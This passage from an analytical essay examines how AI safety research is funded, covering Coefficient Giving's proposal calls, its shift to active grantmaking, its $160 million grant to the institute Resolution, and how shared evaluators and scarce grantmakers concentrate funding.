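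Anyone with a completely new approach therefore faced one of the highest bars. The funder had a sensible reason to be strict, since many such proposals are probably bad and evaluators would struggle to spot the good ones. Elsewhere, the call encouraged variety by asking for methods other than sparse autoencoders for finding features inside models, in the same year that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from that technique.

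A list like this also influences people who never apply. A reader commenting on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* described using the call to help newcomers decide which experiments to do. Applicants who propose what they expect to be funded can see what that is from the 21 published topics.

The technical call closed to new applicants in April 2025, as planned. A separate call for work on AI policy and law was supposed to stay open indefinitely but closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that the funder wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* calls this "active grantmaking". The funder decides what kind of project is missing, finds someone to lead it and persuades that person to take the money. This takes much more staff time than assessing applications.

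Active search could reach researchers with unpopular ideas who would never have applied. But the funder decides where to search based on its view of what is missing, so it won't look for supporters of an approach it hasn't thought of or thinks little of.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving has also started to make much larger grants. It made most of its grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Resolution was set up in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

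Resolution is looking for principled reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. It therefore questions the assumption, behind many leading agendas, that dangerous behaviour will show up in testing. Its researchers plan to combine mathematical theory with experiments, and they hope AI will do much of the work. The areas they list include scalable oversight, theories of how neural networks learn, and game theory, under which they include agent foundations.

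The grant equals more than a quarter of what all 13 funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025, although Resolution will spend it over more than a year. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which could be more people than Arb Research estimated were working on eight theoretical agendas combined.

A large grant to one institute can make a field more diverse overall while concentrating funding within the minority approach it supports. Suppose a field spends $950 million on its leading approaches and $50 million on theory, divided equally among ten small groups. A new theoretical institute then receives $160 million. Theory's share of the field's funding rises from 5 to 18 percent, but the institute now has 76 percent of the money for theory. Concentration within theory rises from 0.10 to 0.59 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where 1 is a monopoly.

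That calculation treats the institute as a single approach. If it consists of five equal divisions that make their own decisions, concentration within theory rises only to 0.12. Resolution plans something like this, with a few research directors who have considerable freedom over their topics, hiring and working culture. But the directors will all report to Irving, and they share a funder and the hope that AI can automate much of their research. Resolution admits that AI may not be able to do this in time, which would hurt every division at once.

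Resolution's main argument for a single organisation is that theories from different areas can fill each other's gaps. If superintelligence arrives in a few years, separate groups that share their work every six months will get few chances to learn from each other. Zollman's simulations suggest that more sharing can do harm, although sharing everything did none when scientists were sure to keep testing the alternatives. The directors' independence could also keep alternatives being tested, provided Irving continues to support divisions whose early results are disappointing.

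The grant may also weaken other groups. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and Resolution acknowledges that it may recruit people who would otherwise have founded their own organisations. It doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. Most of its founders came from two organisations with different funders: the British institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

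Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first, although Resolution hopes to raise more from several sources later. Resolution can pass on a small part of the grant to researchers elsewhere.

### Public money and mathematicians

The British institute's alignment team had previously run the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund for alignment research. The fund was roughly the size of Coefficient's 2025 call and gave researchers another place to apply. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the project, arguing that the field needs more diverse research and that some conceptual approaches can be pursued outside the leading AI companies. Giving through a government-run fund also means that the company whose systems are being studied does not choose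 the projects.

The Alignment Project has a separate budget, but it is not fully independent of Coefficient, because some of the people who ran the project now work at Resolution.

Coefficient Giving has also provided an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Like Refine, the institute is meant to attract newcomers, but they will come from mathematics, which is close to theoretical alignment research, and will already respect Tsimerman.

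Myers estimated that getting a biomedical scientist to change direction would cost about $1 million a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for ten scientists for one year. Mathematicians may cost less because they don't need laboratories. They will probably favour problems they can state precisely, which would strengthen theoretical work but not necessarily make it more varied.

### Weak projects and scarce grantmakers

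Any programme for unusual ideas will pay for some bad research. When Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to compare proposals, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance, so funders can't expect to reject every weak project in advance. The usual precaution is to start small. In its call for policy work, Coefficient Giving normally preferred to begin with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to give more if the project did well.

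Resolution's grant departs from this practice. Its founders have strong records, but the organisation was only weeks old. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need, but not on whether the research succeeds. This would be a poor way to fund an untested idea, though it is easier to defend for a group of established researchers with several ideas.

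Coefficient Giving says that staff time is what mainly limits its work. A funder that split $160 million into grants of $500,000 would have to investigate 320 projects instead of one. A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers will therefore tend to support a few big organisations, even if it would prefer many small ones.

Other funders save time by narrowing who can apply. FAR.AI also gives grants to outside researchers, but according to its *Grantmaking* page, it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record because it has too few evaluators. Nominations are an efficient way to find capable researchers, but established experts are unlikely to nominate someone whose approach they dislike.

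The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets around the shortage of grantmakers by using outside recommenders, who don't have to become full-time grantmakers. In 2025, its twelve recommenders directed an average of about $2.9 million each. This suggests that Coefficient could fund more small projects if it also used outside evaluators. They would not help much with active search, however, because finding a founder for a project that doesn't yet exist takes longer than reading an application.

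A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This change may help unusual projects more than Coefficient's open call did, because applicants have to convince two people instead of a committee. It also brings Coefficient's procedure a little closer to that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### New donors who follow the largest one

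More donors are entering the field, but they won't necessarily bring new opinions. Coefficient told applicants to its policy call that more than 20 other philanthropists wanted to hear about grants it recommended and might also fund their work. A $12 million grant from Coefficient funds FAR.AI's programme. These arrangements put the new donors in the same position as the wheat foundations.

Suppose an unusual project has a 10 percent chance of appealing to any one evaluator. If 20 donors judge it independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will want to fund it. If they all rely on the same evaluator, the chance is only 10 percent, however much money they have.

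New donors have good reasons to rely on Coefficient. It has more experience of AI safety grants than they do, and a donor with no staff could easily fund something worthless or harmful. But donors could get expert advice from different advisers. In the same example, six donors who each hired a different adviser would give an unusual project a 47 percent chance of being funded, far higher than its chance with 20 donors who share one adviser.
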